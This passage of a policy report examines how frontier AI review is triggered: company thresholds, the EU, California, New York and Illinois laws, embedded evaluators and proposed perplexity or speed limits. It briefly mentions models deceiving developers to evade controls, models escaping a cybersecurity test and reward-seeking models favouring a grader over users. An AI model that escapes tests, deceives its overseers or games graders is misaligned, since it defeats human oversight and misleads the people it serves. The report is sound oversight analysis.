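Version 3.4 changed the definition on 8 July to specify that steady or slowing progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic said it wanted to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady trend may simply continue. The August Risk Report described the company's position as of 15 July, a week after the change.

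That report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR, which had access to the unredacted version, calculated that the private figures implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

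Anthropic made the ruling itself, and the estimate was so close to the threshold and so uncertain that either decision was defensible. It is unclear whether the July revision affected the result. Anthropic published the change and gave a sensible reason for it, but because it redefined the threshold one week before measuring itself against it, it will find it hard to persuade sceptics that the two were unconnected.

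On 10 November, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, had concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold.

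Deciding based on expectations is cautious, because by the time faster progress shows up in test results, the research behind it is already done. It also means, however, that the company has crossed the threshold while, by its own account, possibly none of its models has. The clause on mandatory review applies to reports that cover a "highly capable" *model*, so on a literal reading Anthropic could maintain that no such model exists yet and that the next report needs no outside reviewer. But the policy's summary of its plans lists external review among the things Anthropic will do at this threshold, without mentioning redactions. Anthropic could settle the question before the next Risk Report, due by the end of February 2027.

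Outsiders can't easily check the determination itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. According to Zinner, the material METR could not discuss included forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence needed for a determination based on expectations.

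Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop anything. The company plans ambitious security projects, close logging of its AI development and tougher tests of its own safeguards. A separate appendix commits it to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can already make such a case, it must delay until it can too. Neither commitment applies if several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic thinks a unilateral pause would do the least good in that situation, which is arguably also when a careful review of each release matters most.

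### The pause of November 2026

Anthropic nevertheless held back some models that autumn. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the software that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It had also limited its staff's use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. Eadicicco (2026) reported the pause in releases in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

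The same essay announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. Gangwar's *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (2026) reports that the delay applies to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, which moved from November to January. Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) also describes a delay in training. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) instead describes a delay in releasing a finished model.

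Management chose to delay the training. Amodei said that no particular incident or security concern had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the company's steps as "voluntary and unilateral".

The pause in releases is a slightly harder case, because Anthropic had found that something fell below a standard. CyberScoop quotes Amodei saying the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". In the policy, Anthropic promises to keep its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as the first ones it deployed for that purpose. Amodei was describing a higher bar for future models and did not suggest that the classifiers had fallen below the promised level. CyberScoop also gives cyberattacks as one of the reasons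 for the pause, but none of the policy's four thresholds concerns them.

Amodei could also have invoked the commitment to delay when Anthropic is clearly ahead, since the company had declared the research threshold met three weeks earlier. None of these accounts mentions that commitment, and Anthropic would have struggled to show clear evidence of a lead because OpenAI's models were so close behind or ahead. Management therefore most likely paused at its own discretion. Since version 3.1, the policy has expressly preserved Anthropic's freedom to pause development or deployment even where no commitment requires it.

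Anthropic used its discretion to be more cautious here than the rules required, and more cautious than Mowshowitz, a prominent critic, had expected. In October, he had concluded from the prospectus that the company would not slow down on its own. He kept his broader objection after the essay appeared. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't, and he considers even its best practices "woefully inadequate". He also complains that Amodei asserts that careful operation can make the risks very small without really arguing for it.

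His point about inconsistency applies to the pause. Amodei said he might extend the training delay if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress by January, but Anthropic alone judges that progress. If its managers decide in January that the classifiers are good enough, the policy does not require them to show the Trust the evidence before releases resume. The trustees could request an external review of the next Risk Report, but that report might be published after the models are released.

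Anthropic has started to turn some of this caution into rules. Gangwar reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new model in research meant to improve later ones, and is introducing risk assessments for internal training. A fixed waiting period applies without anyone having to decide that a model is dangerous, although someone still has to decide which models count as new. CyberScoop describes the wait as an experiment. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by that date. It is not clear whether the framework will bind the company's own releases or only recommend rules for governments and the industry.

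## Triggers written into law in Europe and the United States

A company cannot rewrite a statute as Anthropic rewrote its own policy in February 2026. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, California passed a law on the most capable models in 2025, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. All four use the amount of computation spent on training a model as an external trigger. Once a model exceeds the threshold, however, they leave many later decisions to the developer, including which changes to the model call for a new assessment.

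### Counting the operations

The laws measure training in *floating-point operations*, the additions and multiplications that computers carry out while a model learns. (The American laws also count operations on whole numbers.) Europe's line is 10^25 operations, or ten million billion billion, and the American line is ten times higher, at 10^26. Engineers usually estimate the total for a language model with a simple formula:

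operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to predict what comes next, and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters.

A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations to train, which is below both thresholds. One with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens takes 2.4 × 10^25, which is above only the European threshold. Its developer would have to train it on about 83 trillion tokens to cross the American one.

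Training often continues after the first long run, and the computation used in later stages also counts toward the legal thresholds. Under *California SB 53* (2025), the total includes fine-tuning (further training on selected material), reinforcement learning and "other material modifications". If the first run took 8 × 10^25 operations and reinforcement learning adds 3 × 10^25, the model crosses the American threshold even though its developer hasn't started a new run. In Europe the total also includes the computation used to generate artificial training data, according to a recital of the AI Act quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

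*Distillation*, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, is harder to regulate. Suppose training the large model took 2 × 10^26 operations, and the small one has 30 billion parameters and is trained on 10 trillion tokens. Training the small model takes only 1.8 × 10^24 operations, less than a fiftieth of the American threshold, though it may have picked up much of the large model's ability. Under the American laws, a model's total includes the training that a developer applies "to a preceding foundation model". A distilled model is a new model, not a modified version of the old one, so on a plain reading the large model's operations don't count.

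New York's law originally closed part of this gap. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, it also covered smaller models of similar capability if their computing cost more than $5 million, but the amended law has no such clause. Europe is stricter, since a distilled model's operation count includes the original model's operations, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). That passage is about whether the small model qualifies as a general-purpose model, but the same count would presumably apply to the 10^25 threshold.

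A company that modifies somebody else's model can also avoid the European duties. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes a rough test: the company takes on a developer's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the original model's training computation. For the 200-billion-parameter model above, that is 8 × 10^24 operations, and someone could remove a model's safety training with a tiny fraction of that.

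### Europe's presumption of systemic risk

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses *systemic risk*, a risk of large-scale harm of a kind specific to the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list the developer's resulting duties, which include testing the model, reducing its risks, reporting serious incidents and keeping it secure. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or expecting to cross it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign Code of Practice*.

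Because this is only a presumption, a developer can contest it. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission may also designate a model below the line if its capabilities or impact match those of the models above it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. None of the American laws has an equivalent to this call-in power. The Commission could use it to reach a distilled model that the developer had left out, provided the Commission or the panel knew enough to suspect the model.

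The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission alone enforces them, and under the timetable in the Act as adopted, it could impose fines from 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. In December 2026 the Commission can therefore fine the developer of a newer model for failing to notify it or for failing to assess systemic risk. The Code of Practice supplies most of the detail about timing, but the Commission can't fine a developer just for departing from it. The Code is a voluntary tool for complying with the Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Meta declined to sign the Code, so it has to show compliance some other way.

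### When the Code requires an assessment

The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's Code sets out a full assessment in four steps. The company identifies the risks, analyses them, decides whether they are acceptable and, if they are not, reduces them and starts again. It must always consider four dangers: weapons capable of mass casualties, loss of human control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation.

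A company must do a full assessment before it puts a model on the market. It must do another when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has materially undermined its case for the model's safety, such as further training, new tools or a serious incident. A material change in how people use the model can also count, which is relevant to products like OpenAI's always-on agents. If the company makes the change deliberately, it must finish the assessment before customers get the new version. For its most capable models, it must also send the Commission's AI Office an updated report every six months, with the exceptions that OpenAI has copied into its own framework.

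Between full assessments, the company runs lighter tests at "trigger points" that it defines itself, which can depend on time, training computation, the stage of development or who has access to the model. Anthropic's old rule of testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute would qualify, but a much sparser schedule might too, because the Code sets no minimum. The company must describe and justify its trigger points in its framework, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of adopting it. Since the company must adopt the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, officials should have about a week to question a weak schedule before launch.

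The Code also offers relief for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which must either have been through a full assessment or have been on the market before the Code. The company then needs no outside evaluators, no six-monthly update and no public summary of its report. To qualify, it must:

- foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question;
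- show that the new model scores no higher than the reference model on light tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk;
- know of no other difference that could materially increase the risk.

OpenAI did not give GPT-4.1 its own system card, reasoning that the model was no more intelligent than o3. That reasoning resembles this exemption, but under the Code OpenAI would have needed scores on dangerous capabilities as well as general ones, and it would have had to send the AI Office its report on o3 first. A company claiming the exemption must also justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office. The regulator therefore has a record of the exemption, which it would not have under the Common Rule.

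Small gains could still add up, because a model that gets the relief can become the reference for the next one, and the Code doesn't expressly stop a company from repeating this with each release. Anthropic's policy handles this better because it compares each new model with those whose risks the company has already analysed in public.

A company decides for itself whether a model's risks are acceptable, and may proceed only if it finds that they are. The AI Office does not approve launches. It receives the report by the day the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the company is acting in good faith and sends an interim version.

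### California makes the company's own rules binding

SB 53, in force since January 2026, places some duties on every developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations, or starts training one and intends to use that many. These developers must publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

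The heavier duties apply only to a developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. It must publish and follow a frontier safety framework, and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model. Because the threshold uses the previous year's revenue, it can lag behind a company's growth. A company that earns $400 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 has no duty to publish a framework until 2028, however capable its models become.

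A company must produce a new report for each new model and each "substantially modified" one. Its framework must describe how it decides when a modification is substantial, so the company defines the trigger for its own report. The company also sets the thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The law requires both rules but doesn't specify what they should be, whereas the nuclear regulation that Edison applied at San Onofre at least listed eight criteria.

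Once a company has written its rule, though, breaking it can cost up to $1 million per violation. This gives companies a reason to write vague rules. Under SB 53, a lapse like Anthropic's three-day delay in 2024 could be a violation even if it did no harm. It would be much harder to prove that a company had misjudged whether a model was "significantly more capable" than the last. A company can also loosen its rule if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. As the law is worded, it could loosen the rule, release a model and publish the justification afterwards.

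The definition of a release also leaves room for argument, because giving outsiders a model "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it does not count as deploying it. Google would have struggled to use this exception for its "experimental" release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was open to the public, but a company could more plausibly use it for a small trial like Microsoft's in India.

A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from models that only its own staff use. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company specifies. The due date is fairly automatic, but the content depends on what the company chose to assess.

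Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Most of the incidents the law lists involve death, injury or an actual catastrophe. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. When OpenAI's models escaped from a cybersecurity test in 2026, the incident would probably have been reportable only if it fit that description, and someone at the company would have had to judge whether it did.

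### New York's amendments and Illinois's audits

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature then replaced much of the text with language from California's law. The original law had applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also replaced a spending test for large developers with California's revenue test. The spending test would have covered a well-funded laboratory that had no revenue yet. The same article reports that the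 amendment cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still lets the company define "substantially modified", but it gives officials more influence over what they see. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours. They must also report on internal use every three months, unless a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services agrees to a different schedule. The office can also write rules and consider additional reporting requirements. For example, it might ask for a list of the updates that a company judged too small to report, which none of the American laws now requires.

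In July 2026, Illinois became the third state with such a law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Its law follows most of the California model and adds a requirement for an annual independent audit from 2028. Neither California nor New York requires one (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the state Senate passed it, would bar the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other, and the audit fee could not depend on the result. The auditor would see unredacted documents and report any material departure from the law, with the company's explanation. Within 30 days, the company would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

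Because the law requires a company to follow its framework, the auditor has to check whether it did, including whether it applied its own triggers correctly. This is the most direct check on screening in any of the four laws, but an audit may come many months after a release. A company that defines "substantial" loosely can also apply the definition loosely and still comply, although the auditor may recommend improvements to its procedures. Much also depends on which records the auditor samples, since an auditor who reads only the company's published reports will learn little about the updates it exempted.

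| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Starts | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Time to report an incident | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| What the company decides | When to run lighter tests; whether a model is "similarly safe" | Which modifications are "substantial" | Which modifications are "substantial" | Which modifications are "substantial" |
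| Main outside check | The Commission receives reports and can designate models | The attorney general can sue | The attorney general can sue; a state office can add reporting rules | Annual audit; the attorney general can sue |

### Is computation a good trigger?

A developer chooses the size of its model and the amount of training data before it starts, so it can tell months ahead which laws will apply. The European Commission defends training computation as a single number that companies can estimate fairly easily. It is also less open to interpretation than OpenAI's "frontier model" or Axon's "substantial ethical risks". Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, two AI governance researchers, argued in 2024 that training computation works well as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look, but should not by itself determine what safeguards a model needs.

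The main objection is that computation is a poor guide to danger. The European Commission itself calls it an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, and its guidelines give the example of a model that takes 10^24 operations to train but can only transcribe speech. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so fixed thresholds are unlikely to work as intended. Distillation supports her argument, as do methods that improve a model after training by giving it better tools or more computing time for each answer.

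A fixed compute threshold can also become outdated. In a statement published with the Code in July 2025, the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the safety chapter wrote that they had assumed its duties would fall on about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 operations within a few years. They wanted the Commission to consider raising the threshold, let developers contest the presumption quickly and explore capability-based tests. The chairs were Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and Matthias Samwald, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025).

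Raising the threshold would exempt large models that are no longer near the frontier, but more models with dangerous abilities would fall below it. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. A dangerous ability that first appeared above the American threshold would then soon be available far below it. A low threshold combined with a test of capabilities would address both problems, but it would bring back the judgment that the numerical threshold was meant to avoid.

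The Commission can adjust Europe's threshold itself. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year from 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them. The department must consider whether developers can apply the definitions before training and whether outsiders can verify the result. A computation threshold is easy to apply before training but harder for outsiders to verify, because the company has the best records of the training run.

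These arguments support using computation to decide which companies need a review process. They give much weaker support for using it to decide when a particular model needs review, because a company can change a model's abilities considerably while adding little computation.

### Enforcing a trigger that the company wrote

The New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect by December 2026, so neither state could have tested a company's use of its own trigger. California's law had been in force for most of a year. The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI violated it with GPT-5.3-Codex, but the allegation depends on an ambiguous clause in OpenAI's framework. Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty.

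If such a case reached a court, good faith might not protect the company. SB 53 excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, but not failure to follow the framework. A judge, rather than the company, would decide what an unclear clause required.

The attorney general would first need to learn of the problem. SB 53 protects employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents if they report violations to the state. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for complaints and share the complaints with directors every quarter. An engineer on a product team who sees a colleague label a major update as minor may fall outside this group, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The state's first annual reports on incidents and employee complaints are due on 1 January 2027, but they will contain only anonymised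 totals, which will not show which company misapplied its own rule.

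## Proposals to take the choice away from the company

Developers still make most of the screening decisions under both these laws and their own frameworks. Four proposals would take some of those decisions away from them. Outside assessors could work in a developer's offices and look for problems themselves, a measurement could trigger a review automatically, a random draw could select decisions that nobody referred, or employees could refer decisions for review.

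### Assessors inside the company

Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models work against their developers, adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every model in use. An assessor who can open the company's records relies less on the company's referrals than a tester who receives one finished model, and may find a model that nobody sent for testing.

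In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess training as well as finished models. He compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman then pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

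On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and workspace. According to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), their access to tools and systems is close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors.

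| Assessor | Access | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with almost the access of the company's own risk team | A broad role covering safety practices, incidents, models and training |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Four claims about whether models subvert their developers' control |
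| METR at OpenAI | Samples of the model versions and records from one training run | Misbehaviour in that run, with priorities that METR sets |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behaviour |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Researchers who analyse the inner workings of models | Problems in training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

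OpenAI's assessors can choose how to investigate, but mostly within boundaries agreed beforehand. For example, METR can decide what to look for in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, but its first assessment excludes smaller runs. In an earlier outside test, METR and Redwood Research found that OpenAI's monitoring did not cover some of its training runs. An assessor limited to one run might never discover such a gap.

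NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz also considers Altman's pledge unmet, though he welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. He thinks the agreements plausibly satisfy the weaker pledge companies made in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

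Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, can ask for more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, so refusals will leave a public record, unlike most screening decisions. Transluce also needs OpenAI's approval for the staff it sends, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

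### Who may read the findings

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can require it to remove certain sensitive findings. Under its terms with Apollo, OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any redaction affects its conclusions.

Another of Apollo's terms limits what it can publish from conversations with staff. If an engineer mentions over lunch that a team started using a new model before anyone had tested it, Apollo can publish this only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours but also gives it some control over evidence that exists only in its employees' memories.

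Transluce cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use, although the case for putting assessors inside companies is largely about such models. The directors on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's findings unredacted. Their predecessors got no routine reports on safety reviews in 2022 and 2023, so a written report from outsiders is an improvement for the directors, though not for the public.

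OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is one of seven principles for outside assessors that it set out in September, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A short delay is reasonable because publishing an unfixed weakness could help attackers. But if the delay is long, customers could get a model before they can read about its faults.

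METR's first large report from inside Anthropic gives an idea of how much redaction can remove. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined data on computing, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

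METR was free to tell readers about Anthropic's redactions, which covered most of the strongest evidence. On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of the British Parliament's business committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. In reply, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, which she said could accelerate other developers. She added: "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

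Her reason is plausible, since details of how Anthropic speeds up its research could help less careful companies do the same. But any company would also want to keep such details from competitors, and readers of the published report cannot tell which concern led to a particular deletion. A state body that can keep secrets could read the full version and report whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions. One such body is Britain's AI Security Institute, which already works with Anthropic on the safety of its models.

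### Whether the assessors are independent enough

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger Gyges (2026) answers "No." METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic. He adds that METR is small and that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it.

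METR took no payment from Anthropic for the report on research speed, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. This answers the worry about money but not the one about friendships. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because a bank supervisor has legal power, while METR's staff are in the building at Anthropic's invitation. METR has some protection because expelling its staff would embarrass Anthropic. Axon's former board members had the same kind of protection, but they could use it only by leaving.

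Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because companies don't yet make standardised safety claims that an outsider could prove or disprove. An accountant can check a bank balance against a statement, but nobody has an agreed method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, so even an independent assessor has to rely partly on judgment. If the company then redacts the evidence, other researchers can't dispute that judgment or learn from it.

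*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for escalating disagreements. An assessment of six weeks or four months, as at OpenAI, is much shorter, though Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027. Continuous presence is particularly important for screening because a team can grant an exemption the week after the assessors leave. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review between visits, but only of a Risk Report.

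### Anthropic's draft bill

A statute could give evaluators a position that the company cannot withdraw. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model beyond human control. The figures resemble those in California's definition of catastrophic risk, but the word "imminently" makes the test much harder to meet.

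Anthropic's leaked draft bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and the government would have to prove to a court that a model was dangerous before blocking it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic promised to rewrite a passage that would override some state laws.

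Licensing gives a public body some control over who may evaluate. Without it, a company that picks its own evaluator can look for a lenient one, and evaluators who want more work have a reason to be lenient. Other ways to limit this include having a regulator approve the choice, as with Meta's privacy assessor, or prohibiting financial ties by law, as Illinois will. Assigning evaluators by lot from an approved list would remove the company's choice entirely.

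An evaluator's reporting duties matter as much as who picks her. If she discovers that a company exempted a dangerous model from its own review but has to tell only the company, the government may not find out until the danger is imminent, when a court case could come too late. A duty to tell a regulator about any serious breach within, say, three days would make her discovery a trigger outside the company's control. The duty would also make staff more guarded around her, so it works best if she can read the records without their help.

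### A limit tied to a measurement

The laws described earlier start their duties at a fixed amount of training computation. OpenAI's leaders have proposed a measurement closer to what a model has learned. *Perplexity* measures how well a language model predicts text it has not seen. For each token, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the measure uses the probability it gave to the one that actually came next:

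perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n )

Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short phrase probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, its cube root is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse of that, 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If a better model gave each token a probability of 1/2, its perplexity would be 2. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

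On 30 November 2026 Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits on how far their models may exceed human ability, and revise those limits over time. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman wrote that giving up human control would be worse than never building superintelligence. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested perplexity as the measure for these limits, an idea that came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

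Under most current rules, a model goes ahead if nobody refers it for review, but under this proposal a company that had reached the limit would have to stop until it had made its case. The measure would also reflect improvements in training methods, which counting computation does not. A small model that predicted text as well as a large one would get the same score, however little computation its training took.

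Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected the measure to push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at finishing tasks without making it better at predicting text. A company at its perplexity limit could therefore stop pretraining and put its money into reinforcement learning, which could make models less safe. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI in which models increasingly favoured what a grader preferred over users' instructions as reinforcement learning went on. A developer can also make a model more capable after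 training by giving it better tools, which don't change its perplexity.

A company that wanted to stay under a limit might easily game the score by choosing test text its model predicts badly, or by leaving similar text out of the training data. OpenAI's published figures measure how well its models predict the company's own code, so outsiders can't repeat the test. If companies used public text instead, copies would soon turn up in training data and distort the scores. An outside assessor could keep a secret collection of text and test every company's models on it, but the companies would still have to hand over the right versions.

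Amodei has proposed limiting the speed of AI progress instead of the level of ability. White's letter describes this as a "speed limit on recursive self-improvement", meant to keep humans in the loop as AI speeds up the research that improves AI. METR's report gives an idea of how precisely that speed could be measured. It used an index that Anthropic compiles from many tests of ability, and estimated that scores since October 2025 had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, according to Bot Mutiny. If the legal limit were twice the earlier rate, whoever chose the method would decide whether Anthropic had broken it.

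A measurement can still be useful if it starts a review without deciding the outcome. Companies could agree to a full assessment whenever any one of several measures, such as computation, perplexity or a test of practical tasks, crossed a set threshold. Keeping several scores down at once is harder than keeping one down, and the main harm from a false alarm would be an unnecessary review.

### Random checks of decisions that nobody referred

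Measurements cover only what somebody thought to measure, so another proposal is to take a random sample of the decisions that nobody sent to review and check whether the screeners were right.

Suppose a company exempts 100 decisions in three months and gets five of them wrong. An auditor picks 20 at random and reads them closely, leaving 80 unread. The chance that all five mistakes are among the unread ones is:

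80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96 ≈ 0.32

The sample therefore has a 68% chance of including at least one mistake. To raise that to 95%, the auditor would have to read 45 of the 100. If she recognised only half the mistakes she read, she would find at least one in a sample of 20 about 41% of the time.

Random sampling is a poor way to find a single dangerous exemption. If only one of 100 exemptions is wrong, a sample of 20 has a one in five chance of including it. A clean result is also limited reassurance, because even if 12 of the 100 were wrong, the sample would miss them all about 6% of the time. Sampling works better against repeated errors. If a manager wrongly exempts one launch a month and the company checks a random fifth of exemptions, there is a 93% chance that at least one of the manager's wrong exemptions will be checked within a year. The manager also can't know in advance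 which exemptions the auditor will read.

The work of random checking does not grow in proportion to the number of decisions. If a company exempted 1,000 decisions from review and 50 of those exemptions were wrong, a random sample of 20 would include at least one mistake about 65% of the time. That makes random checks attractive for a process as large as Meta's automated risk review.

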